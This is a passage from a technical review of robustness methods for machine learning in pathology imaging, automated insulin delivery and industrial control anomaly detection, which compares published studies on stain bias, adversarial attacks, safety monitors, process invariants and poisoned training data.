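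Batch correction can also remove real differences between patients. Suppose a feature is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and tumours make up 90% of the patches at one hospital and 10% at another. Subtracting each hospital's average leaves tumours at 0.1 in the first hospital and 0.9 in the second, and normal tissue at −0.9 and −0.1. The smallest gap between tumour and normal shrinks from 1 to 0.2, so a little noise can cause errors. If one hospital had only tumours and the other had none, every patch would end up at zero. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* describes separating technical from biological differences as a continuing challenge.

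Scanning the same tissue in several ways avoids this confusion, because any difference between matching images must then be technical. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, uses a public collection of 46 human tissue types prepared with 13 stains and digitised on seven scanners. Training works as follows:

1. Choose two combinations of stain and scanner, and take images of the same 900 locations under each.
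2. For each image from the first set, compare its features with those of all 900 images in the second.
3. Adjust the model so that the matching location becomes the most similar, and the other 899 become less similar.

In simplified form, the loss for one image is

−ln(e^(s_match/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)),

where sⱼ is its similarity to image j, s_match is its similarity to the matching image, and τ is 0.07. All 900 candidates share one stain and scanner, so the model can find the match only from the tissue. The training adds adapters equal to less than 5% of the original model's size and requires no diagnoses.

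Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, also retrained existing models to ignore stains and scanners. The table compares the average robustness index for the five models that both teams tested. The scores before retraining come from Filiot and colleagues and differ by at most 0.011 from those in the SPECTRA paper.

| Foundation model | Before | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
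|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |

Phikon-v2, the weakest model, improved most when Filiot and colleagues retrained it. On lymph node images from five Dutch hospitals, its index rose from 0.019 to 0.702. Before retraining, about 52 pairs matched only by hospital for every pair that matched only by tissue. Afterwards, pairs that matched only by tissue outnumbered those that matched only by hospital by more than two to one. None of the five hospitals had contributed images to the retraining.

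These gains did not make the models less useful. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% improvement in performance, but that figure is based on the models' ranks on three benchmarks. The underlying scores changed much less. On one benchmark of 63 slide-level tasks, the average rose from 54.9 to 56.6. SPECTRA also improved average classification on 38 cancer tasks for all seven models it was applied to. However, several models became less well *calibrated*, meaning their predicted probabilities matched their actual accuracy less closely. A laboratory that uses a fixed probability threshold for treatment would need to recheck it.

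The SPECTRA result is easier for others to use, because the team published its code and training procedure. The paper by Filiot and colleagues, who work for the company Waiv, had no methods section as of September 2026. The SPECTRA scores are probably slightly too high, because the team used the robustness index itself to decide when to stop training. SPECTRA's training images also come from neighbouring slices of the same tissue samples, so a model can learn little from them about differences in how surgeons remove tissue or how laboratories preserve it.

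Generic augmentation can also help. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter with strong augmentation and found fewer signs of the source dataset in the resulting features. This method needs no matched scans. But in Gao and colleagues' tumour experiment, stain jitter, the tailored augmentation, outperformed every generic one, so knowledge of how slides vary is probably still worth using.

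### How plausible are attacks on medical images?

To change a diagnosis with an adversarial example, an attacker has to alter the image before it reaches the model. Sceptics can reasonably object that someone with this much access has easier options, such as swapping two patients' images or editing the final report. Securing the hospital's network would prevent all three attacks, whereas adversarial training would address only the altered image.

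A person may notice a swapped image because it doesn't match the patient's earlier scans, but may miss an adversarial example because it still looks like the right patient. The attacker may also be an insider who doesn't need to break into anything. For example, a clinic that profits from operations could alter its own images before sending them to an insurer's model. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) note in *ROAST* that researchers have fooled several diagnostic systems for COVID-19 into giving wrong answers with high confidence. These experiments show that the models are vulnerable, but not that anyone is likely to attack them.

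Recalls give some idea of how often ordinary errors occur. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) cites a study of 950 AI devices cleared for sale in the United States. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. An attack that nobody noticed would not appear in recall records, so the records cannot show that attacks are rare. But every new hospital brings a new combination of patients, stains and scanners, while an attack requires someone with access and a motive. A maker of pathology software should therefore usually deal with differences between hospitals first.

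This work can also give some protection against attacks. Filiot and colleagues targeted stains and scanners in their retraining, but all ten of their models also lost less performance under adversarial attack afterwards. The average loss fell from 35.3 to 26.2 points. The loss fell from 31.1 to 7.7 points for Virchow2 but only from 41.9 to 38.8 for Phikon-v2, so a team that expects attacks cannot rely on this side effect.

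### The insulin loop

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas stops making insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues absorb glucose. An automated system replaces it by repeating a cycle:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes.
2. Software estimates how much earlier insulin has yet to act, known as *insulin on board*, and may forecast future glucose.
3. A controller chooses a dose, and a pump delivers it.
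4. The insulin gradually lowers glucose, which changes later readings.

The delay in the last step makes the loop dangerous. Insulin can take up to six hours to act fully, and nobody can remove it once the pump has delivered it (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, *GlucOS*, 2024). Too much insulin can kill within hours, and too little can kill within days. The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL.

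Suppose a person's glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120, and one unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 50. The correct dose is 2 units. Five minutes later, the reading is still close to 220 because the insulin has barely started to act. A controller that ignored this insulin on board would give another 2 units, and after six readings it would have given 12 units, enough to lower glucose by 600. Each dose would look reasonable given the current reading, so a test that checked one decision at a time could miss the fault.

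Glucose from a meal can rise faster than injected insulin acts, so a controller that responds only after glucose rises will respond late. Forecasting the rise lets the controller deliver insulin earlier, but if the rise never comes, the person receives insulin they don't need.

A false reading can have the same effect. If the true level is 90 and an attacker changes the reading to 210, the controller in this example gives 1.8 units, which could lower glucose far below 70. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who breaks into the Bluetooth connection between the sensor and a phone. Attacks made a forecasting model mistake normal glucose for high glucose in up to 100% of cases for some patients who had not eaten, but in only 67.4% for others.

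Accidents are much better documented than attacks in medical devices too. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) counts 92 recalls, 2.73 million adverse event reports and just over 14 security vulnerability reports for automated insulin systems over about a decade. These numbers do not measure the relative risk of accidents and attacks, because vulnerabilities are weaknesses rather than attacks, and an adverse event may not be the device's fault. They do suggest that a defence should work whether a bad command comes from a bug or an attacker.

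### Safety rules for an insulin monitor

One such defence is a monitor that checks every command before the pump carries it out. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained neural networks to predict whether a command would lead to dangerously high or low glucose. They then added 12 safety rules to the training. For example, a command is unsafe if glucose is below 70 and the pump does not stop, or if the controller increases insulin while glucose is below its target and falling.

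The loss included a penalty of w × |y − r|, where y is the network's estimate of the probability that a command is unsafe, r is 1 if any rule classes the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight given to the rules. If a rule classes a command as unsafe and the network gives it a 0.3 probability of being unsafe, the penalty is 0.7w.

The team tested two kinds of network on two simulators, with 8,800 runs on each. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no memory, and the other was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence of readings, here covering 30 minutes. The table gives F1 scores on unaltered data.

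| Monitor | Glucosym simulator | T1DS2013 simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MLP trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The rules alone were much worse than either network. They still helped the MLP, but they made the LSTM worse, probably because they pulled it towards answers that were often wrong. On the second simulator, the rules were right only 61% of the time, compared with 99% for the LSTM. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rules improve robustness without sacrificing accuracy. The LSTM's accuracy fell by only about one point on each simulator, but its F1 fell by seven points on one and five on the other.

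In return, the monitors became more stable. The team measured *robustness error*, the share of inputs for which a perturbation changes the monitor's output. Adding the rules reduced this error by up to 54.2% on average under the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, and by up to 22.2% under random noise. This is probably because a rule's output changes only when a value crosses a threshold, so small input changes usually don't affect it, and a network trained to match the rules gains some of that stability.

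Robustness error doesn't measure whether answers are right, so the F1 scores under attack are more convincing. The LSTM trained with rules had the highest F1 on both simulators when an attacker knew the whole model, although it did worse than the plain LSTM on clean data. A manufacturer choosing between the two would therefore have to estimate how often interference will occur.

The experiment does not show that safety rules are better than a generic defence. Zhou and colleagues dismissed adversarial training as resource-intensive and unable to cover every possible attack, but did not test it. They compared the rules only with undefended networks, and only under random noise and single-step attacks. An adversarially trained LSTM might have gained as much stability, with a larger or smaller loss of performance on clean data.

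A system that detects an unsafe command must also correct it. *KnowSafe* combines learned forecasts with rules about realistic glucose changes and suitable corrections. In simulations, it prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for a method based only on data. The design assumes that its sensor readings are correct or that another system has already detected any false ones.

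### Detectors trained on selected patients

Elnawawy and colleagues try to detect false glucose readings before they reach the forecasting model. An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like and flags those that differ too much. But people vary so much that a detector trained on all patients' data may accept almost any reading. One patient in their data often had glucose above 130 mg/dL without any attack, so a falsely high reading looked normal.

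Their method, ROAST, therefore trains the detector on patients whose data are easier to tell apart from attacks:

1. Simulate an attack on every patient and score its impact over time.
2. Group patients with similar scores, and select the group on which the attack has less impact.
3. Train the detector on that group's normal readings, plus attacked versions of them.

For insulin delivery, this selected three of 12 patients, though testing still covered all 12. Across three medical datasets and three types of detector, average recall rose by 16.2% against an attacker with limited knowledge of the forecasting model and by 3.93% against one with full knowledge. Only one of the datasets concerns glucose, while the others concern deaths and sepsis in hospital.

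The choice of training patients seems to matter in itself. In the first setting, ROAST had higher recall than detectors trained on randomly chosen patients or on all patients, even when those detectors also trained on attacked readings. Average recall also rose for the patients ROAST left out, from 0.65 to 0.71 in a broader test with four attacks and five detectors.

The smaller gain, 3.93%, is less useful than it looks because most of it came from a detector that also raised many more false alarms. The figure is an average over three detectors. The one that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours gained 9.90%, while the other two gained 1.88% and zero. The precision of the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.60 to 0.39, so its false alarms per correct detection rose from about 0.7 to 1.5.

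False alarms could be a serious problem in daily use. The two simpler detectors are set to flag about half of their training data. That makes some sense when half of the data are attacks, but the team kept the same settings for the ordinary detectors, which trained only on normal readings. At one reading every five minutes, a detector that flagged half of all normal readings would raise 144 false alarms a day. The experiment can still show which training data work better, but neither version is ready for patients.

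The attackers in these tests also did not know about the detector. An attacker who did could look for a reading that fools the forecasting model without appearing abnormal, which Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge could reduce recall. Even when attackers lacked this knowledge, ROAST had lower average recall against projected gradient descent (0.62) than a detector trained on all patients and attacked readings (0.65).

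ROAST is partly generic, because its detectors and attack algorithms apply to many kinds of data, and its training on attacked readings resembles adversarial training. Its choice of patients is the part tailored to the problem. The comparison does not include adversarial training of the forecasting model itself, so it cannot show whether that or ROAST would protect patients better.

### Limiting the harm from a compromised model

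Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the forecasting model may be malicious. Their system, GlucOS, lets any forecasting model propose doses but compares them with those of a simple controller that reacts only to measured glucose and insulin on board. The design is a version of the simplex architecture, with a limit on how far the two doses may differ.

The limit is based on the fact that, over a long enough period, every correct controller has to deliver about the same amount of insulin, because the amount depends mainly on what the person eats. A good forecast affects the timing of insulin more than the total. GlucOS therefore allows the forecasting model to deliver up to three hours' worth of background insulin in advance. Background insulin is the amount a person needs even without food, because the body constantly produces some glucose.

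Suppose a person needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, which makes the allowance 3 units. The simple controller proposes 0.1 units for the next five minutes, and a malicious model proposes 1 unit. Each of the malicious model's doses uses 0.9 units of the allowance, so only 0.3 units remain after three doses. After the fourth, GlucOS limits the model to the simple controller's dose. The simple controller counts the extra insulin and can reduce its own doses while the body's glucose production uses up the excess. An attacker could still cause low glucose, but could not deliver unlimited insulin.

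The team tested the limit on 21 simulated patients, using a model that requested ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, the patients' glucose was always dangerously low, which would have killed real people. With it, their glucose was in the target range 78.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% under correct dosing and the American Diabetes Association's recommended minimum of 70%. This is strong evidence for the limit, but the result does not separate high from low glucose in the remaining 21.8%, so it is unclear whether the team met its goal of keeping time below 70 mg/dL under 4%.

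The limit also restricts honest models. The table shows the average time in range when nobody attacks.

| Age group | Simple controller | Forecasting model with limit | Forecasting model without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 77.3% | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 82.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 88.3% | 92.9% | 93.5% |

Adults and children kept almost 90% of the benefit of forecasting. Adolescents kept only about 12%, so a single limit may not suit everyone.

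GlucOS has two further checks for dangers other than a malicious model. The first compares the commands the pump receives with those the controller issued. If the pump's driver software sent a 3-unit dose twice, for example, the check would block the second. It detected every added, dropped or altered command in a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, and raised no false alarms during a week of use by a person.

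The second check compares the observed and expected changes in glucose. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, GlucOS stops delivering insulin. If this continues for more than two hours, it alerts the user and hands over control. The check covers causes that no software test would find, such as exercise or a pump needle that has entered a vein. In one person who used the full system, the check was triggered 9% of the time over 90 days. No episode lasted longer than 65 minutes, and exercise caused all the long ones in the week the team examined.

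Stopping the pump is only a temporary solution, because a person without insulin becomes ill, whereas a car that has pulled over can usually wait for help. GlucOS therefore eventually has to involve its user. The evidence from real use is encouraging but limited. One person's glucose was in range for 97.2% of a week with the forecasting model, compared with 96.3% of the preceding two months without it. Six students tried only the system's early warnings of low glucose. Their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, but there was no control group.

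GlucOS assumes that nobody has tampered with the sensor. If an attacker changes a reading from 90 to 210, the simple controller also gives too much insulin, just as a stuck float can make both controllers in a water tank respond wrongly. As described, the check on glucose changes looks for unexpectedly fast falls, so it would not detect a reading that an attacker keeps falsely high. GlucOS and ROAST therefore protect different parts of the loop. A system could use both if the detector did not raise too many false alarms.

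### Correct outputs that arrive too late

A device can also fail if its model gives the right answer too late. Swami ran an image classifier on a small computer of the kind a medical device might contain, while other programs competed for its processor and memory. The computer had to process one image every 100 milliseconds.

| Where the classifier ran | Average time, no load | Average time, heavy load | Slowest 1%, heavy load |
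|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processor | 10.6 ms | 10.6 ms | about 11 ms |
| Main processor | 14.5 ms | 104.0 ms | at least 165.1 ms |

The outputs stayed essentially the same in every condition, so both versions would have passed an accuracy test. But on the main processor under heavy load, the average processing time was longer than the interval between images. A device that processed every image in turn would fall behind by 4 milliseconds per image, or 2.4 seconds after a minute. Averages can also hide the problem. When other programs loaded the main processor to only 25%, the average was 33.4 milliseconds, well within the interval, but the slowest 1% of images took at least 111.4 milliseconds.

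Swami used a general image classifier rather than a real medical device, and chose the 100-millisecond deadline as an example. The two versions also used different software and numerical precision, so the graphics processor may not account for all of the improvement. The experiment still shows that timing needs to be tested separately under realistic load. Swami proposes adding this test to the evidence manufacturers give the FDA.

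Robustness methods can also make a device miss deadlines. Running the classifier ten times in sequence, as some randomised defences do, would take about 106 milliseconds even on the graphics processor, which would miss the deadline even with no other programs running.

Insulin delivery has much looser deadlines. GlucOS runs a cycle every five minutes and takes an average of 4.3 seconds to complete it, so a delay of 165 milliseconds would not matter. Missed cycles matter more. In real use, about 3.5% of cycles failed, or roughly ten a day, mostly because of problems communicating with the pump. Each command sets the pump's rate for 30 minutes, so a recent command still applies after one missed cycle, but a long run of failures would leave the pump without current instructions.

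## What has been found in industrial control?

Control engineers had a theory of robustness decades before deep learning. They needed one because mathematical models of a plant "are almost never perfect", as Dahleh and Verghese teach in *Robust Stability in SISO Systems*. In 1981, Lehtomaki's doctoral thesis brought older and newer robustness tests for feedback systems into a single framework, organised by the kind of error in the model.

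Schuster (2023) sets out the usual procedure in *Multivariable Robust Control*. The engineer describes the set of plants that the real one might be, checks that the controller keeps every plant in the set stable, and then checks that it performs well enough on every one.

### A range of plants

Suppose x(k) is the distance between a tank's level and its target at step k. The controller makes a correction of K times this error, and the plant responds with g times the correction, so

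x(k+1) = (1 − Kg) x(k).

The plant's gain, g, is 1 by design, but a new pump might move more water than expected. The error shrinks only if 1 − Kg is between −1 and 1, so Kg must be between 0 and 2. The table shows what each step multiplies the error by.

| True gain g | Controller with K = 1 | Controller with K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 (design value) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
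| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| 4.5 | −3.5 | −1.25 |

With K = 1, the controller removes the whole error in one step if the gain is as designed, but it tolerates only gains below 2. Lowering K to 0.5 raises that limit to 4, but the controller then needs five steps to reduce the error to 3%.

Knowing the range of gains allows a better choice. Frazzoli (2011), in *Robust Stability*, describes a gain between g₋ and g₊ by its midpoint and its relative half-width,

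w = (g₊ − g₋) / (g₊ + g₋).

For this loop, the best fixed K is 1 divided by the midpoint of the gain's range, and the worst factor is then w. If the gain lies between 0.5 and 2.5, K should be 0.67, and each step removes at least a third of the error, which is the most any fixed K can guarantee. If measurements of the pump narrow the range to between 0.9 and 1.1, K can be 1, and each step removes at least 90% of the error.

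Like a range of pump gains, a norm limit on image pixels defines a set of changes and requires good behaviour for all of them. But an engineer can measure a pump's gain, whereas a limit of 8/255 per pixel does not correspond to any particular cause. The guarantee for the pump is also stronger, because simple algebra covers every gain in the range, while adversarial training only searches for bad cases.

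A controller designed for a range of gains can still fail under a change that the range doesn't include. If the level reading arrives one step late, the loop is stable only when Kg is below 1. The controller with K = 1 then oscillates forever even at the design gain, and the one with K = 0.5 is stable only for gains below 2 instead of 4. A valve that sticks completely has a gain of zero, and no choice of K can correct that.

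### What learned detectors model

A stable controller still acts on false readings, so plants also need a way to detect false readings and tampered equipment. Many researchers use machine learning for this. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that records of normal operation are much easier to collect than records of attacks. Most detectors therefore learn only from normal operation. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning*, describe the common design, in which a neural network predicts or reconstructs the sensor readings and the detector raises an alarm when the real readings differ too much.

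The standard test is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working water purification plant in Singapore with six stages and 51 recorded sensors and actuators. According to *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017), the plant's operators recorded seven days of normal running and four days with 36 attacks, 26 of which targeted a single point in a single stage. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes one attack in which the attacker falsified a level sensor and switched off a pump to make a tank overflow.

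Physical laws limit which false readings look plausible, because a plant's sensors all measure parts of one process. If a level sensor shows a falling level while the flow meters show water entering and none leaving, something is wrong, even if each reading is normal by itself. In a photograph, by contrast, each pixel can change a little without making the scene impossible. Researchers have evaded learned detectors, but Ozbek and colleagues note that realistic manipulation has to satisfy the constraints of the process.

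### The cost of false alarms

False alarms are expensive because an operator may have to decide whether to stop production, and they can have ordinary causes. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) found that SWaT's chemical sensors drifted between the normal and attack recordings by up to 18 times their usual spread, because reagents ran low and probes became dirty. This drift and a scaling fault in the software gave their detector a precision of 0.16, or about five false alarms for every correct one. Removing these sensors and fixing the fault raised F1 from 0.27 to 0.756.

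New equipment, such as a wireless link, can cause false alarms too. Some detectors monitor the timing of messages on the plant's network, which is very regular on a wired link. In simulations by researchers at RWTH Aachen University, reported in Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, the standard deviation of the time between messages was below 0.5 milliseconds on a wired link but above 1.4 on a wireless link with interference. Suppose messages arrive ten times a second, their timing follows a normal distribution, and the detector allows a deviation of 2.5 milliseconds. A standard deviation of 0.5 milliseconds would cause about one false alarm every two days, while 1.4 would cause about 64,000 a day.

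The Aachen team also tried a highly generic method, a detector based on a large language model. Monitoring all of SWaT required more memory than their 96 GB machine had. When they applied the detector to separate parts of the plant, it raised alarms almost constantly, and nobody could tell why it had raised any particular one.

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues write in *GeCos Replacing Experts* that heavily automated detectors raise alarms that are difficult to interpret, while expert systems need such detailed knowledge of each plant that they are impractical to deploy. Zhan and colleagues similarly report that hand-built models of plant behaviour are not widely used, because complex processes are hard to model completely.

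### Process invariants

A *process invariant* is a relation between readings that always holds in normal operation. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) distinguishes two kinds used on SWaT. Some depend on the state of the plant: when a certain valve is open, for example, the flow meter behind it must show flow. Others hold in every state, such as the mass balance of a tank:

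A × (change in level) = (inflow − outflow) × Δt,

where A is the tank's cross-section and Δt is the time between readings.

Suppose a tank has a cross-section of 2 m², water enters at 1 litre a second, and none leaves. In 5 seconds the level should rise by 2.5 mm. If an attacker makes the reported level fall by 1 mm a second, the reading drops by 5 mm instead, a discrepancy of 7.5 mm. Meters are never exact, so the check needs a tolerance. Nijsse and colleagues use 1.5 times the discrepancy that 99.9% of normal readings stay within. If that discrepancy is 2 mm, the tolerance is 3 mm, so the false reading fails the check.

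The accuracy of the meters limits what a mass balance can detect. A level sensor that drifts by 10 mm an hour adds 0.014 mm to the discrepancy in 5 seconds, far below the tolerance, but is wrong by 24 cm after a day. Checking the balance over an hour might not help, because a flow meter that reads 1% too high causes a discrepancy of 18 mm an hour in the same tank, which is more than the sensor's drift.

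Engineers first derived invariants by hand from a plant's design. *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*, from 2016, tested one coded directly into a controller and found that even this simple experiment revealed difficulties with using invariants in a working plant. Software can now mine invariants from operating records. Nijsse and colleagues, for instance, fit each tank's change in level to the readings from all the plant's flow meters and keep the equations that fit well. The form of the equation is tailored to water systems, but the fitting is automatic, so the method requires much less expert work.

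Mined rules can reflect how a plant is usually operated rather than what is physically possible. In one SWaT attack, the attacker switched off a pump and a standby pump took over. The mined rule linked the flow to the first pump alone, so it flagged the continuing flow. The alarm was useful in this case, but flow from a standby pump breaks no physical law. The same rule would raise a false alarm whenever operators switched pumps for maintenance, unless the training record included such a switch.

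### How many attacks break an invariant

Nijsse and colleagues cite Geumhwan Cho's *Attack-level failure analysis of invariant-rule-based anomaly detection in industrial control systems* (2026), an audit of SWaT's attacks in which mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 (36% to 44%). They say the invariants miss attacks on stages without suitable meters and attacks whose effects stay within normal noise.

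Their own count gives a similar result. They merged adjacent attacks, which left 35 on SWaT, and also tested Water Distribution (WADI), a related testbed. They counted an attack as covered if more than 1% of its readings broke at least one invariant.

| Testbed and rules | Attacks covered | Share of attack readings in covered attacks | Normal readings that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 5 rules | 12 of 35 | 10% | 0.21% |
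| SWaT, 9 rules | 20 of 35 | 82% | 0.36% |
| WADI, 7 rules | 3 of 14 | 20% | 0.14% |

The jump from 10% to 82% is mostly due to a single attack, which drained water from one stage for ten hours and accounts for about two-thirds of attack readings. Nijsse and colleagues say they loosened the mining criteria after the five rules missed this attack. The figure of 20 of 35 is probably optimistic, because they tested the rules on the same attacks they had used to adjust them.

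An attack can also count as covered without producing a useful alarm. An attack in which 1.1% of readings break a rule is covered, but an operator would see only about three times as many violations as usual. With readings every 5 seconds, the usual rate of 0.36% produces about 62 violations a day, though many of them may come in clusters that an operator could treat as one.

Physical knowledge can protect a plant only if the plant has the meters needed to apply it. On WADI, the mining found no reliable mass balance, because WADI did not meter all the water that consumers drew. On a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, it found no links between actuators and flows and only three weak balances, so the check accepted everything.

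One learned detector has a much higher detection count, finding 24 of 26 "relevant" SWaT attacks (92%), according to Pinto and colleagues (2026). The rate would be 67% if the ten attacks they left out counted as misses. A plant owner comparing such figures therefore has to check both which attacks were included and what counted as a detection.

### Contaminated training data

Learned detectors and mined invariants both assume that the records of normal operation really are normal. An unnoticed attack, a missing label or a badly merged file can break this assumption. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues published a test of what happens to 11 detectors when it fails. They contaminated the SWaT training data in three ways:

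- adding attack readings chosen at random and treating them as normal
- adding the attack readings most similar to the average normal reading
- adding random noise to some of the normal readings.

The number of added or altered readings was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. Each combination was run three times, and 33 clean runs for comparison brought the total to 429. The data used to set the alarm threshold and test the detectors stayed clean. The table shows eight of the 11 detectors.

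| Detector | What it looks for | Clean F1 | Attack readings missed when clean | Largest drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | A sequence it cannot reconstruct | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | A reading in a sparser region than its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | A reading with other readings mostly on one side | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | A single reading it cannot reconstruct | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
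| Nearest neighbours | A reading far from its fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | A reading outside a learned boundary | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | A reading that breaks the main linear patterns | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | A reading that random splits quickly isolate | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

Most of the detectors that did best on clean data were also the most fragile. 1% of random attack readings reduced the F1 of the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.848 to 0.335. A detector that raised an alarm at every reading would score 0.217 on this data, so the nearest-neighbour detector retained little of its value. The autoencoder's F1 fell more gradually, to 0.566 at 10%.

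The difference follows from how the detectors work. If attack readings make up 1% of the data, they move the average by only about 1% of the distance between them and the normal readings, so a method such as PCA, which summarises all the data, hardly changes. A nearest-neighbour detector compares each new reading with the few most similar readings in its memory. If five of those come from an attack, the next reading from that attack looks normal.

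The experiment probably exaggerates this effect. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random, so the contaminated training data and the test data contain different seconds of the same attacks. At 1% contamination, they added about 2,800 attack readings, one for every 20 seconds of attack, although some detectors trained on only a sample of the data. The results therefore show how well a detector recognises an attack it has already learned to treat as normal. An old, unnoticed incident in a real plant's records might do much less to hide a different attack.

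The tests with noise are less informative because the noise was only 15% as large as each sensor's ordinary variation and barely affected any detector. It was also random, unlike the error from a sensor that reads too low for weeks.

The isolation forest did not get worse under any contamination, but it missed 42% of attack readings even with clean data. The one-class SVM and PCA are better compromises. The SVM's F1 is 0.062 lower than the local outlier factor's on clean data, but 0.53 higher when each is at its worst. If those two cases were the only possibilities, the SVM would have the higher expected F1 whenever the chance of contamination exceeded about 10%. Ozbek and colleagues used one dataset and did not tune all the detectors equally, so plant operators would need to repeat the comparison on their own records.

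### Physics checks against generic defences

Direct comparisons of adversarial training with physics-based detection are hard to find. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* generates adversarially altered samples for a detector on SWaT data. Nijsse and colleagues compare physics checks with a different family of generic defences for a detector that several plants train together.

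In *federated learning*, each plant trains the shared detector on its own records and sends only the resulting change in the model's weights (an update) to a central server. This keeps the records private, but one dishonest plant can train the detector to miss an attack. Generic defences look for suspicious updates. One of them, norm clipping, limits the influence of any update above a set size by shrinking it, and requires no knowledge of water systems. The physics check instead examines the training records and excludes a plant if more than 1% of its readings break an invariant.

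The team simulated ten plants, three of them malicious. When the malicious plants trained on false records, three generic rules (norm clipping, plain averaging and the median) accepted all of their updates. Recall on the attacks that the malicious plants were meant to hide fell by 2.7 to 8.6 percentage points. A rule called FLTrust, which compares each update with one trained on trusted data, limited the loss to 1.4 to 2.0 points. The physics check excluded every malicious plant in these tests and no honest ones.

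But the physics check accepted all the malicious plants that altered the update itself, because they had trained on genuine records. FLTrust limited the loss from these attacks to 1.5 points. A federation that expects both falsified records and altered updates therefore needs both kinds of defence.

In a harder test, the attackers knew all the invariants and could adjust their false records to comply. With nine invariants, 63% of the adjusted batches passed the check. However, the adjustment made the records less effective, and together with the exclusion of the batches that still failed, it removed 78% of the damage, averaged over five generic rules. With only five invariants, the check added no significant benefit beyond the adjustment. One adjusted batch contained a flow of −62 m³ an hour, in a plant that produces about 1 m³ of water an hour. A limit on each sensor's range would have rejected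 it, so the physics check could probably be made stronger with almost no extra effort.

The physics check had little practical benefit because the detector found few of the targeted attacks to begin with. In 20 runs that replayed recorded attacks, the detector with plain averaging flagged 19.8% of the targeted attack readings when only honest plants took part, 13.3% when malicious plants joined, and 18.6% when the physics check was added. Overall F1 did not fall under attack, so an operator who watched only that score would have missed it. The ten "plants" were ten slices of a single recording from SWaT, so one set of invariants suited them all. Real utilities with different tanks and pumps would each need their own set.

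### Evidence from working plants

These experiments all use testbeds or simulations, and often old data. The Singapore University of Technology and Design, which runs SWaT, lists releases up to March 2026 in its *Summary of available datasets*, but Nijsse and colleagues used the December 2015 release. Training and testing on the same few days gives little evidence of how well a detector would work in a new season, with a replaced pump or after a year of wear.

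Attacks on real plants are well documented. Zhan and colleagues mention the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, and the attacks that cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Nijsse and colleagues cite a report by the security company Dragos, which counted 119 ransomware groups targeting industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 a year earlier. Intruders stayed inside operational networks for an average of 42 days. That is six times as long as SWaT's entire recording of normal operation, so a plant could easily collect a week of training data during an intrusion and record the intruder's activity as normal.

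*Attackers are reaching water PLCs*, from the newsletter themondaybrief, reports that a coordinated attack hit the control equipment of roughly 36 community water systems in Minnesota in July 2026. It also describes an update from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about a confirmed victim elsewhere in the campaign, where someone had rewritten a controller's program to disable its safety shutdown and alarms without alerting the operators.

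The CISA case matters for where engineers put a detector, though none of this measures how well any detector works. An invariant coded into the controller, as in the 2016 experiment, is open to the same tampering as the alarms. A check on a separate computer would survive a change to the controller's program if it received its readings by a route the attacker could not alter. Several of the affected utilities fell back on manual operation, which requires enough trained staff but no learned model.

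## When is a generic method the better choice?

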